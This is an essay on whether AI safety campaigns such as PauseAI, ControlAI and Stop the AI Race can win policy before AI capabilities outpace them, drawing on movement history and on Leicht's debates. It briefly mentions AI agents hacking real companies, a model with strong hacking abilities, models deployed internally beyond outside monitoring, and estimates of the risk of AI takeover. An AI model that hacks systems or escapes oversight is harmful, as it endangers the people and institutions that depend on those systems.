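# Movement timelines and the pace of AI progress

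## What is being compared, and why the comparison matters

Social movements usually change policy slowly. In the United States, 34 years passed between the Surgeon General's 1964 report on smoking and the 1998 Master Settlement Agreement, in which the largest cigarette makers accepted limits on their marketing and agreed to pay the states for treating smokers. AI companies, by contrast, release new flagship models within months of one another.

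Since 2023, several campaign groups have tried to slow or stop the development of frontier AI, the most capable models at a given time. They take many of their methods from older movements, and it is unclear whether those methods can work fast enough. The answer affects where donors should give their money and volunteers their time. If movements take too long, the people in them would do more good elsewhere, but if movements can work in time, believing otherwise is itself harmful. In *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it*, da Rui and Fournes of the campaign group PauseAI describe the assumption that nobody can stop AI development as a self-fulfilling prophecy, because people who hold it do not try.

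The events of Thursday, September 3, 2026 illustrate the difference in pace. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, which made major gains in science, coding and cybersecurity, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). The same day, Senator Bernie Sanders announced a bill to pause advanced AI development and permanently ban superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at nearly everything. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) called him the first prominent American politician to seek an outright ban. His bill still had to go through Congress, while the model was already available.

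### Strategies, levers and windows

A movement with a norm-shifting strategy tries to win policy by first changing what the public considers normal or acceptable. For example, once most people think it shameful to drive home drunk, a legislator who wants a stricter alcohol limit has little to fear from voters.

An incremental strategy tries to win a large change by accumulating smaller ones, often place by place. Opponents of plastic bags might persuade one town to charge for them, then another, and go to the national parliament once half the country already pays. In AI, the nearest equivalent is American state law. In the New York State Assembly's *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (2026), the lead sponsors of three such laws called recent reports of AI agents hacking real companies a warning shot. State laws are vulnerable because Congress can displace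 them with a federal law, which lawyers call preemption.

Tobacco campaigners used both strategies together, and the two are easy to conflate. The best-known AI campaigns mostly use norm-shifting alone. They want to make a halt to frontier development thinkable, but they ask for the whole halt at once rather than in steps.

Advocates also differ in whether they work as insiders, who brief and negotiate with decision-makers, or as outsiders, who put public pressure on them. One insider is a former safety researcher, writing as Ishual, who runs the group ControlAI's work in Canada more or less alone. In *You (yes You) might secretly be really good at xrisk advocacy!* (2026), he reports briefing more than 135 Canadian lawmakers since July 2025, for at least half an hour each. A march past OpenAI's offices is outsider advocacy. Letters from constituents fall somewhere between, since they put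 pressure on the same lawmakers whom insiders brief.

The Overton window is the range of policies that people can advocate in public without seeming extreme. In most towns, a proposal to ban private cars falls outside it, whatever its merits. PauseAI US, a separate organisation from PauseAI, wants to move the window towards simply not building dangerously powerful AI. Its organisers open with their largest demand because, they say, most Americans have never heard that a pause is possible. The essay *AI safety needs a different kind of movement* argues that even an ingenious policy would achieve almost nothing if it fits within today's political limits, so advocates should work on changing those limits.

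A policy window is a short period in which legislators can enact a change that was politically impossible before. For example, a council that has refused for ten years to pay for a pedestrian crossing may fund one in the month after a car hits a child. The Overton window, despite its similar name, concerns what people can acceptably say.

A policy lever is a specific means of control, as a speed limit is for driving. Levers on AI include export controls on chips, licences for developers, and thresholds on training compute, the amount of calculation used to build a model. PauseAI's formal proposal (2024) would restrict any general system that has more than 10^12 parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), takes more than 10^25 arithmetic operations to train, or is expected by its developers to exceed GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023. Developers could train such a system only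 if they could guarantee its safety. An international agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency would approve training runs, and inspectors would look for secret ones by tracking chips, energy use and data centres.

This approach works only while dangerous training is expensive enough to notice. PauseAI acknowledges in its proposal that falling costs may one day let somebody train a potentially superintelligent model for a few thousand dollars. PauseAI's capability limit, GPT-4, was near the frontier when PauseAI set it, but after GPT-6, halting there would mean going back to less capable models.

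### Movement time and available time

Movement time is the number of years a movement needs from its organised start to a binding policy win. Dating the start and the win takes some judgement. According to *Will AI safety become a mass movement?*, in the newsletter Transformer, British abolitionists formed their founding committee in 1787, won the act prohibiting the slave trade two decades later, and took another three decades to end slavery itself. Their movement time is 20 or 50 years, depending on which counts as the win. For AI the start is easier to date, because the first of today's campaign groups formed in 2023. If these groups take 34 years, as tobacco control did, they will win in 2057.

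Available time is the number of years left before AI development reaches a point where the policy the movement seeks could no longer achieve its purpose. A movement is in time if it can finish before then. No one knows how many years the movement needs or how many it has. A more basic difficulty is that people mean quite different things by "too late".

The most literal meaning is that AI has crossed a threshold of capability. A ban on building superintelligence does nothing once somebody has built one that people cannot control. On this reading, available time is an AI timeline, a forecast of when AI will reach a stated level, and the deadline is definite once that level is chosen. OpenAI defines artificial general intelligence, or AGI, as AI that can outperform humans across most economically valuable work. Axios reported that in the week of Astra's release, OpenAI's leaders and Nvidia's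 chief executive spoke openly of AGI's arrival. The deadline may therefore be now for someone who thinks the danger begins at AGI, and later, though perhaps not much later, for someone who thinks it begins at superintelligence.

AI could also become too embedded to withdraw. Da Rui and Fournes observe that many governments are building AI into public and critical infrastructure, including defence, and will find it extremely hard to act against the companies that supply it. Withdrawal becomes harder with every hospital or ministry that comes to depend on a model, so no single date marks when it is too late, and the change is easy to miss. Social Change Lab, a group that studies protest movements, says in Waging Nonviolence's *Where is the AI safety movement?* that many people do not realise how quickly AI is entering hiring, policing and health care, and that by the time they see the risks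 in full it may be too late to act.

The industry could also become too powerful to regulate. In August 2025 investors and AI executives launched Leading the Future, a network of American political action committees, with more than $100 million to spend supporting candidates who favour the industry and opposing those who do not. Da Rui and Fournes expect this problem to get worse as companies gain access to more powerful AI, which they could use to sway public debate. This is probably the least firm of the deadlines, because lobbies can also lose strength. The cigarette makers that signed the 1998 settlement once had one of the strongest lobbies in Washington.

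These deadlines can fall years apart, and they apply to different policies. Suppose, for illustration, that armies and hospitals will be unable to give up AI by 2030 and that superintelligence will arrive in 2035. A movement that wants to withdraw existing systems then has about four years. A movement that wants only to prevent the training of stronger ones has about nine, unless the industry becomes too powerful to restrain before then. A rule requiring companies to report accidents would be worth having in either year. Whether movements are too slow therefore depends on which policy they are trying to win.

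### From expert work to public campaigning

Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* ("normies" is slang for ordinary people) describes a field that for years excluded the public by design. Researchers, executives and officials talked among themselves because they saw little use in explaining advanced AI to people who did not draft policy, and they worried that publicity would set off a race to build it. The worry had some basis, since Nick Bostrom's 2014 bestseller *Superintelligence* helped motivate the founding of OpenAI.

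The inside approach produced results. President Biden issued an executive order on AI in October 2023, Britain set up a well-staffed institute to test models, and safety advocates got testing and transparency requirements into the European Union's AI Act of 2024. But President Trump later rescinded the order, and Transformer reported that by late 2025 the EU was preparing to weaken and delay its act.

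The turn outward began in March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, organised an open letter calling for a six-month pause in developing giant AI systems. More than 30,000 people signed, but no pause followed. Max Tegmark, a co-founder of the institute, told The Guardian six months later that he had not expected one, because many corporate leaders privately wanted to pause but none could do so alone. But the letter gave people a demand to organise around, and several groups took it up.

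PauseAI was the first to build a protest network around the demand for a pause in AI development. Joep Meindertsma, a Dutch entrepreneur, started the group on a chat server in 2023, and by that November it was protesting outside the first international AI Safety Summit, at Bletchley Park in England. It is now a federation with groups in more than 15 countries. It wants a treaty to pause the most powerful AI systems until binding international safety standards are in place. In the federation's handbook, PauseAI Global rules out a permanent stop and says the pause is meant to give legislation time "to catch up". Such a pause would allow more time for slower reforms, but campaigners would have to win it in the time already available.

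PauseAI US, founded by the former animal welfare activist Holly Elmore, has much the same aim as PauseAI. In *Holly Elmore*, a short profile by the Future of Life Institute, she describes grassroots lobbying for an international treaty to pause frontier AI until there is representative oversight and work can continue safely. The two organisations have fallen out, though more over conduct than policy. In *PauseAI has officially disendorsed PauseAI US*, PauseAI objected to attacks on people's character, which it considers incompatible with its commitment to nonviolence.

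ControlAI also dates from 2023 and grew out of the AI startup Conjecture. It holds no demonstrations, although it once hired a blimp, according to Transformer's *A brief guide to the groups protesting over AI*. It demands a worldwide prohibition on superintelligence, which is narrower than PauseAI's pause but has no end date. ControlAI has given more than 100 briefings to members of Congress and their staff since mid-2025 and helped constituents send over 195,000 messages. It is an insider group with almost no interest in incremental steps, and it declines to support measures that do not reduce the risk of extinction, such as moratoriums on data centres. In *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, ControlAI's Miotti (2026) urges governments to act now instead of waiting for another warning shot, whereas Da Rui and Fournes think that a pause will almost certainly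 need a triggering event.

Stop the AI Race is the newest of the four. Its organiser, Michaël Trazzi, spent a week on hunger strike outside Google DeepMind's London offices in 2025 and led the group's march through San Francisco in March 2026. The marchers demanded that the heads of the big AI companies publicly commit to stop developing new frontier models if every other major lab credibly does the same. The writer Robin Sloan, who joined a second march in July, liked the demand because somebody could actually meet it. SFist (2026) pointed out that Chinese companies would have to agree as well. A campaign could win a promise from a chief executive quickly because it needs no legislation, but the promise would not be binding, and in February 2026 Anthropic had dropped its own commitment to pause. By September Trazzi (2026), in *Michaël Trazzi's Quick takes*, was calling on San Francisco's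 mayor and supervisors to declare an emergency and enforce a pause within the city.

By then the demands had spread well beyond the groups that started them. In July, Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported that more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies had signed a petition for an international framework able to slow development. *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026) described bills for a ban in the United States and Britain. According to *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026), more than 70 British parliamentarians asked Andy Burnham to back the British legislation, but the government told them it was not the right approach. Irreplaceable's *National Walkout to Freeze AI* lists a nurses' union and the climate group Sunrise Movement, alongside Stop the AI Race, among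 the partners in an October 20 walkout.

### Three positions

Whether any of this can matter in time is in dispute, and the main views come down to three:

- Movements that shift norms and stack up small wins need decades, AI leaves only years, and people who want to affect it should put their effort into something faster.
- Campaigners should build a movement now, because a policy window may open at short notice and only people who have already organised will be able to use it.
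- AI will work its way into the economy and public institutions slowly enough for gradual change to keep up.

Much of this disagreement is about facts, such as how long movements take and whether the tobacco and climate movements are typical or just well known. The speed of AI is also disputed, and it can be measured in several ways, because a new capability may arrive long before people depend on it, and a policy lever may fail before either happens. It also matters how fast public worry turns into organisation that a politician can count, and whether organised groups get more out of a crisis than unorganised ones. Some of these quantities may be linked. PauseAI UK expects AI progress to be the main driver of its growth. If that is right, faster AI shortens both the time available and the time a movement needs, and the comparison depends on which shrinks faster.

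## The case that movements are too slow for AI

People who think movements are too slow for AI make two arguments. The first is that recruiting and training people, building coalitions and changing minds all take time, so work that starts now may have an effect only after the decisive years have passed. The second is that the policies that would be useful for AI keep changing, while members of a movement stay attached to the demand that brought them in. This second argument would hold even if powerful AI were thirty years away, whereas the first depends on it arriving soon.

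### How long a recruit takes

In *Is the time crunch for AI Safety Movement Building now?* (2022), Leong, who describes himself as a movement builder, works out the delay for an imaginary local group that trains AI safety researchers. Its organisers spend two years developing good programmes and two more expanding them, then run the group for five. Members take five years to become capable researchers and then do five years of useful research. The total is nineteen years, so if a group had started when he published the post in June 2022, its members' useful research would end in 2041.

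Nineteen years is the time until the group has done all the good it will ever do, so the first results would come sooner. On the same figures, somebody who joined in the first week would be a capable researcher by mid-2027. Even that may be late, because in September 2026 the heads of OpenAI and Nvidia were already talking about AGI's arrival.

Leong put the chance of short timelines between 25 and 70 percent, and he wanted would-be organisers to start sooner rather than give up. Several readers thought it was already too late. Thomas Woodside replied that if AGI was five years away, recruiting undergraduates would not matter at all, and that even with ten years the critical period had probably passed. Leong added a note to his post calling this view plausible. Another reader, Abby Hoskin, asked whether people who feared short timelines shouldn't leave community building and work directly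 on the technical problem.

How quickly a movement can act depends largely on whom it recruits. Woodside made an exception for technology executives, policymakers and established machine-learning researchers, who already have skills or power that a student would need years to acquire. A third commenter suspected that many leading safety researchers had done useful work within about a year of entering the field. Protesters need even less training. Campaigns also take time, since volunteers must learn to organise and unions must agree on a position before endorsing one, but Leong gives no figures for these delays, and several can overlap. His argument is therefore strong against plans to train a new generation of specialists, but weaker against plans to hold protests or have people write to legislators.

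Getting large numbers of people to protest may be harder than it sounds. *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* describes an experiment in several countries that tested how well competing political narratives about AI's economic effects mobilise people. The narratives shifted people's policy preferences as intended, but made them less likely to take part in political action and lowered support for the more extreme petitions. If real campaigns have the same effect, they could persuade people but gain few members. However, the narratives were about jobs and automation, and people may respond differently to a warning about their survival.

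### Demands that go out of date

The second argument comes mainly from Anton Leicht, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace who writes about the politics of AI. In *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement* (September 2025), he argued that a popular movement would probably do more harm than good, even by the standards of people who worry most about AI.

He starts with how movements hold together. Members commit to a broad idea and some specific demands, and they judge success by whether they are winning those demands. Leaders who change a demand can look like traitors, and arguments over the change often split the group. A movement that has marched for a proposal therefore has more trouble dropping it a year later than a small group of experts would.

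He argues that AI policy needs that kind of flexibility because nobody yet knows which rules will work. The right rule depends, for example, on how strong Chinese models are and on which stage of development yields most of the gains. He says a movement might have demanded, and later regretted, a pause at the level of GPT-4 or a limit on training runs of around 10^25 FLOP. PauseAI's formal proposal of 2024 contains both demands.

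Regulators measure training compute in FLOPs, or floating-point operations, each of which is a single piece of arithmetic, such as multiplying two decimal numbers. A chip that performed a million billion FLOPs a second would need about 317 years to reach 10^25, though ten thousand such chips would get there in twelve days. The count was a fair guide to a model's abilities while developers made progress mainly by training larger models on more data. They have since found large gains in training models further after the main run and in using more inference compute, which lets a model calculate for longer before it answers. Two models on the same side of a training threshold can now differ greatly in ability. Leicht's *A Moving Target* describes how the European Union's lawmakers ran into this problem with their AI Act. The GPT-4 limit became outdated simply because developers went past it.

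A movement could in principle update its demands if its members could see that the old ones had stopped working. Leicht compares this with road safety, where campaigners can count deaths, so they can move from seat-belt laws to car design to speed limits, and everyone can see that the aim is the same. A fall in the risk of human extinction cannot be observed in this way. Some apparent victories may even raise the risk, as when a company stops releasing its most advanced models and uses them only internally, where outsiders cannot monitor them.

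A movement also cannot avoid the problem by asking only for things that will stay useful. Requirements to publish safety plans or protect whistleblowers make sense whatever kind of AI comes next, but Leicht doubts that they can rouse anybody. Campaigners who call AI the most dangerous invention in history and then ask for a reporting rule sound as if they do not believe their own warnings. His example of a demand big enough to hold a large group together is Brexit, which united people with very different complaints about the European Union. He adds that the coalition could not be moved to another cause afterwards, and cites the poor results of the anti-EU party UKIP. That claim is doubtful, since UKIP's former leader, Nigel Farage, later gathered many of the same voters around immigration.

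Leicht also expects a movement without a stable demand to drift. Most people who dislike AI do so because of jobs, the environment or the power of big technology companies, and those causes have larger constituencies than catastrophic risk. People who fear for their jobs want AI out of the workplace, and a company could satisfy them by keeping its models in-house to build stronger ones, which people who fear losing control of AI would consider among the most dangerous ways to use it.

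Signs of this drift had appeared by the spring of 2026. In March Senator Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced a bill to halt data centre construction. Transformer's *AI populism's safety problem* pointed out that the bill left "safe" and "effective" undefined and offered no path to an international treaty, and judged safety advocates very junior partners in the coalition against AI. Some of the anger had little to do with the models. According to *AI populism's warning shots* (2026), after an Indiana councilman approved a data centre, someone fired 13 shots at his home and left a note opposing data centres.

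Violence of that kind is relevant to Leicht's last worry, that a movement could damage the faster work going on alongside it. Few people can tell AI safety groups apart, so officials may hold a protester's worst behaviour against a policy analyst who never met the protester. He thinks organised campaigning could also discredit support that already exists. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed moratorium on state AI laws, which he credits to public opposition that senators believed was genuine, voiced by figures such as Steve Bannon. If safety funders had organised that opposition, the moratorium's supporters could have dismissed it as manufactured. This objection is much weaker against people who organise themselves than against movements that donors incubate.

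### Going to fewer people

Leicht would put the effort into expert advocacy and into narrow groups, each speaking for one constituency on one issue. His model is Encode, a youth organisation that made progress by campaigning for laws on child sexual abuse material. Similar groups could represent artists on copyright or workers on automation. Such a group has less room to drift from its issue, and a scandal inside it would not discredit every AI safety organisation.

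In March 2026, Leicht set out a sequence for the expert side in *Press Play To Continue*. Governments would first require transparency, safety reports and protection for whistleblowers, while hiring people able to use the information. They would then build up a market of independent assessors to check whether companies keep their promises, and pass precise legislation to address the problems the assessors found. He thought this could happen within "months to years". A month later, in *Seductive Salience*, he advised keeping such work out of the news. He argued that once an issue becomes prominent, its fate depends on the economy and the news cycle, so rules that need precision should be settled before then. He made an exception for policies such as large-scale redistribution, which he thought legislators would never pass without public pressure.

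ControlAI also goes straight to decision-makers, though with a much blunter message. Alfour (2026), who originated its campaign, explains the thinking behind it in *The Spectre haunting the "AI Safety" Community*. Most lawmakers have never heard of superintelligence or the risk of extinction, so he thinks campaigners should just tell them, and that policy organisations waste effort on looking respectable. In little more than a year, ControlAI briefed over 150 British lawmakers, and 112 came out in support. That is quick, although voicing support is a much smaller commitment for a lawmaker than voting for a binding law.

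The best evidence that a few people can change policy quickly comes from Washington. In ChinaTalk's *How AI becomes a political crisis*, an interview from the summer of 2026, Leicht says that alarmed banks contacted the Treasury after Anthropic's Mythos model showed strong hacking abilities. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and White House chief of staff Susie Wiles became closely involved. In his account, an administration that had promised to leave AI companies alone then intervened heavily, without a mass movement playing any part.

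But the resulting policy relies on defenders who get a model early being able to fix the weaknesses it finds before anyone else has it. Leicht notes that this works for software but not for biology, because nobody can stockpile vaccines against every pathogen a model might help design. So the insiders acted quickly, but their policy lacked the precision that he gives as his reason for preferring them to crowds.

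People inside the companies are closer still to the decisions. In September 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), an essay by Anthropic's chief executive, argued that the industry must improve its models more slowly so that work on preventing harm can keep up. It appeared days after an employee, Jacob Coxon, resigned and made accusations against the company. In *Is AI safety a smokescreen?*, Legum (2026) thought the resignation had partly inspired the essay. If so, one employee got a response within days. But Legum called Amodei's proposals relatively toothless and saw no real sign that Anthropic was holding back its own models.

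### What older movements suggest about bypassing the public

The Sentience Institute, which studies how societies come to extend moral concern to new groups, provides some historical support for the insider route. A summary of its case studies, written mainly for farmed-animal advocates, covers movements against slavery, abortion and the death penalty, and for Fair Trade and prisoners' rights. It also draws on other researchers' studies. The summary scores each movement on its success and tactics to look for correlations, and separately identifies findings that recurred across the cases. The correlations are weak evidence because the summary covers so few movements.

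Several findings support going around public opinion. Legislators have passed laws that the public did not support, and their own attitudes affected the outcome more than the public's did. Changing public opinion also takes a lot of money and effort, and weak evidence suggests that a high public profile makes legislation harder to pass. The institute therefore advises advocates to look for chances to approach decision-makers directly, without waiting for favourable polls.

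It attaches two conditions. Unpopular laws are easier to introduce and carry out where voters cannot overturn them by ballot initiative, and politicians feel freer to ignore the public on technical questions than on moral ones. American federal law meets the first condition, since the country has no national referendum, but California, where several leading AI companies have their headquarters, allows initiatives. A reporting standard or a chip-tracking rule is technical enough to meet the second condition and pass quietly, but a ban on superintelligence is not, because its supporters present it as a question of human survival. Politicians therefore seem most able to bypass public opinion on the policies that pause campaigners consider inadequate.

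The institute also recommends that credible professionals press for change first and that a wider public join later. Members of Parliament led the British campaign against slavery before it sought mass support, and Britain was among the first countries to ban the slave trade. The American Anti-Slavery Society began with broad public messaging and grew quickly, but American campaigners won little for enslaved people until they changed their approach. Recent and fairly successful efforts to suspend executions in the United States began with European institutions, the American Bar Association and Supreme Court justices, and local campaigners joined afterwards.

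This only partly supports the case against movements. The British campaign did eventually turn to the public. The institute also found that the more successful movements had spent a larger share of their resources on education and changing attitudes. It suggests that such work may matter because it mobilises supporters, even where it fails to shift wider public opinion. Many technical experts have been warning about AI for years, so the same advice could be a reason to start the public stage now.

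### Whether a simple demand can last

Leicht's examples of outdated demands are both technical, but a movement can keep the same basic demand and leave numerical thresholds to whoever drafts the law. The open letter of March 2023 asked companies for a pause or, failing that, governments for a moratorium (The Conversation, 2023). Sanders was asking Congress for much the same thing in September 2026. The demand was still current after three and a half years, although the thresholds had gone out of date.

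Leicht answers that the slogan gives power to whoever drafts the law. He believes that a pause observed only by the United States would send chips, money and researchers to other countries, where AI development would resume beyond the reach of democratic legislators. A pause would therefore need an enforceable treaty to work, and a treaty takes far longer to negotiate than a domestic moratorium takes to pass. Politicians facing an election would choose the quicker moratorium and put off the treaty. Partial victories help most causes, but he thinks a domestic moratorium without a treaty would be worse than nothing.

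*Contra Leicht on AI pauses*, a reply from the spring of 2026, disputes the forecast. It predicts that the national security establishment would resist a pause by the United States alone, so the president would either veto it or seek an international one. Leicht responded that this requires officials strong enough to delay a popular law for months or years, yet unable or unwilling to kill it. The reply also raises an objection that is harder for him to answer. His plan ends in targeted laws that nobody has yet specified, and it does not say what governments should do if the assessors conclude that only a worldwide halt would be safe.

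The data-centre bill is a limited test of Leicht's prediction that safety advocates would lose the details that matter to them, such as a ban on exporting chips. The bill included a ban on exports to any country without comparable protections, but it had almost no chance of becoming law, so nobody had yet needed to trade the ban away for votes.

### Why insiders may need a public behind them

Insiders can ask companies and officials to act, but they usually cannot force them to. *The current bottleneck is political will not research* argues that most good safety practices have been known from the start but companies under competitive pressure have not adopted them, so somebody has to enforce them. It cites tentative estimates by a researcher named Greenblatt. He puts the risk of an AI takeover at about 45 percent if perhaps ten people inside each company are trying to implement safety measures,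 which is roughly today's situation, and at about 7 percent if there is a strong international agreement, real enforcement and a slowdown. These are one person's guesses, but even half that difference would make work inside companies a poor substitute for political power.

Insiders may also lose the will to push for change. Williams (2026) makes this charge against effective altruism in *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It*. The movement, which tries to find the most effective ways of doing good, has supplied much of the AI safety field's money and staff. In *I was Zohran's campaign manager*, themayadecline (2026), a former campaign manager for New York mayor Zohran Mamdani, argues that any rule strong enough to matter will cut AI companies' profits, so advocates should not expect even the friendlier companies to help. She also expects the fight over AI to continue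 for decades after the first basic regulation passes, a worrying prospect for anyone who thinks only years remain.

Leicht rejects the comparison with tobacco, where poor campaigners needed public support against a rich industry, because AI safety groups have money and access. He tells companies to compromise now because angry voters will impose something worse later. That advice also relies on the public, since a company has a reason to settle early only if it believes the anger is coming, and he gives popular feeling much of the credit for the 99 to 1 vote. He disagrees with movement builders about whether anyone needs to organise that feeling. He responds to the charge that this keeps citizens out by arguing that elected officials may reasonably try to solve a problem first and let voters judge the result.

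Political backing can also come from money, which can be raised faster than a mass membership can be built. Three weeks before the midterm elections, Hashim and Irwin (2026) reported in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* that the industry's main political fund had received no new donations in the previous quarter, while funds that favour AI safety had become a major force. Those funds still needed voters who wanted regulation, and Hashim and Irwin reported that they had them.

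### What Leicht changed his mind about

Leicht has changed some of his views since 2025, but not his view on whether building a movement is wise. Responding to the spring reply, he agreed that a movement against AI would happen either way and objected only to tying the fear of extinction to it. By the summer he was telling ChinaTalk that a marginal, coordinated slowdown might work, but that an indefinite pause would crash the stock market and so never pass.

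In November, Leicht (2026) went further in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*. He still calls a pause a blunder, because development would probably resume in worse conditions. Pacing means choosing the speed of AI development, faster when security is good and slower when institutions cannot cope. He expects governments to attempt it in the near future and wants workable methods and means of enforcement ready before they do, since policymakers will otherwise adopt a flawed version.

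This fits poorly with his argument in March. Radical campaigners sometimes help moderates by making them look reasonable, but he said a pause had no moderate version for anyone to adopt. He cited Democratic senators who dismissed the data-centre bill as "idiocy" within hours. Eight months later he described a fragile consensus in Washington and San Francisco for what looks very like a moderate version. The protesters did not necessarily create this consensus. Amodei attributed his own change of mind partly to how fast AI had advanced since the summer, and the new moderates include company heads as well as politicians.

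Pacing may also fall short of what the more worried insiders want. Amodei published a second essay on November 30, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, lists its proposals for legislation, including outside evaluators with employee-level access and a speed limit on AI that improves itself. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, welcomed the essay as a step forward but thought that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. America's lead over China is far shorter than that, so he concluded that the slowdown would probably have to be international. Pacing, the fast route, would then need the same slow treaty that Leicht cites as an objection to a pause.

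Leicht told ChinaTalk that the Congress taking office in 2027 would feel obliged to act on AI before the next election. Like PauseAI, he therefore expects a policy window, but he wants bill text and means of enforcement ready for it rather than an organised public.

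## The case for building a movement before the policy window opens

PauseAI's case for organising the public before a policy window opens depends on two claims. The first is that political change comes in bursts, so the average length of past movements is a poor guide to how soon the next one could win. The second is that only people who have already organised can use a burst.

Suppose a policy window has a 5 percent chance of opening in any given year. The chance of at least one window is then about 23 percent within five years and about 40 percent within ten, even though the average wait is twenty years. Those odds may be good enough to justify preparing, but if AI progress leaves a movement only five years, it would still most likely see no window.

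### Why policy changes in bursts

The political scientist John Kingdon popularized the idea of policy windows in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), which drew on 247 interviews with people who worked on health and transport policy in Washington. He wanted to explain why officials suddenly take seriously an idea they have ignored for years. He argued that three things happen at the same time, largely independently. Officials come to see some condition as a problem, often after a crash or bad figures. Specialists draft and revise proposals, whether or not anyone is interested. Politics changes when an election brings in new people or the national mood shifts.

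A policy window opens when a new problem or a political change prompts officials to look for a response. Someone with a proposal ready can then present it as a solution to whatever is worrying them. Supporters of federal funding for urban public transport first promoted it as a way to relieve traffic jams, then to reduce pollution, and later to save fuel.

Kingdon's windows close quickly, because officials soon feel that they have dealt with the matter or lose interest. Once a window is open, nobody has time to work out a policy from scratch. This supports preparing early, but the people who prepare in his account are mostly patient, well-connected specialists, and few of them lead a mass membership. His account therefore supports Leicht's position at least as much as PauseAI's. On LessWrong, a forum where much of the AI safety debate takes place, robo (2024) also worried mainly about missing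 plans. In *robo's Shortform*, robo predicted a moment when 40 percent of people would realise that AI could take over, and complained that almost nobody was working out what governments should do then.

Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones, in *Agendas and Instability in American Politics* (1993), explain why policy changes so little between bursts of change. Congress cannot attend to everything, so it leaves most subjects to small groups of officials, companies and specialists who share a favourable view of the industry concerned. Baumgartner and Jones call this arrangement a policy monopoly. They borrow the term punctuated equilibrium from evolutionary biology to describe the overall pattern of long stability broken by short periods of rapid change.

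Nuclear power is one of their main examples. For about two decades after the Second World War, the Atomic Energy Commission and a sympathetic congressional committee oversaw it and treated it as a technology of progress. Then some scientists raised doubts about safety, and opponents took those doubts to courts, state regulators and other committees, where the industry had less support. Press coverage turned hostile, which drew in more critics. American utilities placed their last reactor orders of that era in 1978, a year before the accident at Three Mile Island, which is often thought to have caused the turn against nuclear power.

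In later work, Jones and Baumgartner examined yearly changes in each category of American federal spending since the late 1940s. Most changes were tiny and a few were enormous, with fewer moderate ones than a bell curve would contain. This is good evidence that bursts of change are a normal part of policymaking, but it is no evidence that they favour campaigners. The nuclear monopoly itself began in a burst of enthusiasm for atomic power.

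Neither book offers a way to forecast the next burst. A window is easiest to recognise after someone has used it to pass a law, so researchers can easily miss the windows nobody used and the many well-prepared campaigns whose window never came.

### Hidden opinions

The economist Timur Kuran studied a different source of sudden change, in work that led to his book *Private Truths, Public Lies* (1995). People often hide what they think because speaking up is risky, and the risk falls as more people speak. Each person therefore has a threshold, the amount of visible support they need before joining in.

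Suppose all ten members of a town council privately want to restrict AI in the local schools. Ann will say so whatever the others do. Ben and Carla will each speak once two colleagues have spoken. The other seven need three, four, five, six, seven, eight and nine colleagues to go first. Ann speaks, but nobody follows, because Ben and Carla are both waiting for a second person to speak. A visitor would conclude that the other nine are content.

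Then Ben reads something alarming and decides that one colleague is enough. He joins Ann, which makes two speakers, so Carla speaks too. Three is enough for the next councillor, and so on until all ten have spoken. Only Ben has changed his mind, and only about how many colleagues he needs. But if Carla had needed four colleagues instead of two, only Ann and Ben would have spoken. The visitor could not have told these two councils apart in advance, because the councillors hide how many colleagues each of them needs, and a forecaster would have to know that.

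Kuran drew that conclusion himself and argued that revolutions would keep surprising people. He cited a survey of East Germans conducted a few months after the Berlin Wall fell. Only 5 percent said that a year earlier they had expected a peaceful revolution, and 76 percent said it had surprised them completely.

Da Rui and Fournes hope for such a cascade. Fournes used to work in finance, where he noticed that fund managers keep their clients if they lose money when everyone else does, but go out of business if they lose money alone. Politicians who worry about AI also face more risk if they speak out alone, so a visible movement would make it safer for them to speak. At PauseAI's conference in Brussels in February 2026, Saskia Bricmont, a member of the European Parliament, agreed with the group's position but asked for more public support.

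The theory fits politicians better than the public. Many people already tell pollsters that AI worries them, and people who keep quiet because they care more about other issues aren't hiding a conviction that a cascade could bring into the open.

Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic in September 2026 may have set off a cascade. He said almost everyone at Anthropic and OpenAI believed there was a decent chance that their systems could kill everybody by the end of the decade. *The politics and possibilities of 'AI could kill us all'* (Merchant, 2026) reports that safety researchers still at both companies then said publicly that they shared the worry, and that people who rarely talked about AI began asking Merchant whether it would kill them. Merchant, a critic of the technology industry, thinks it will not, though he expects the idea to help the movement against AI. However, the resignation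 may only have given Coxon's colleagues a new occasion to speak, since many employees of AI companies had already made their concern public by signing July's petition.

### How people forget that opinion has moved

People may also underestimate how fast opinion can change because they forget past changes. In *Overton window shift amnesia*, Elmore recalls that almost none of the older people around her supported gay marriage in 2000, though many of them now believe they always did. She argues that people don't store their old opinions, but remember something like "I'm kinder than average" and apply it to today's standards. Past victories then look easy, and what is impossible now looks as if it will always be impossible. Kuran's theory suggests a less innocent explanation for some of this, since people have good reason after a cascade to claim they agreed all along.

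When Elmore began organising in 2023, safety experts in Berkeley told her that voters did not care enough about AI, that extinction was too weird a subject for a mass movement, and that regulation could not stop technical progress. Some people also told her that trying to stop it would be wrong. By mid-2026, she writes, Americans ranked the danger from AI above abortion or guns as an issue, and the former presidential candidate Mitt Romney had called extinction risk the country's most urgent priority. The White House had used export controls to cut off access to Claude Fable, Anthropic's most advanced model. The White House's former AI adviser, who a year earlier had wanted to let companies "cook", had endorsed an article saying that development should stop immediately if the chief executives' warnings were true.

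Acceptable public positions on AI had changed faster than companies' obligations. Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far* reported that Anthropic had called for the world to have the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier development. The newsletter also reported that President Trump had signed an order on testing frontier models, but that the tests were voluntary.

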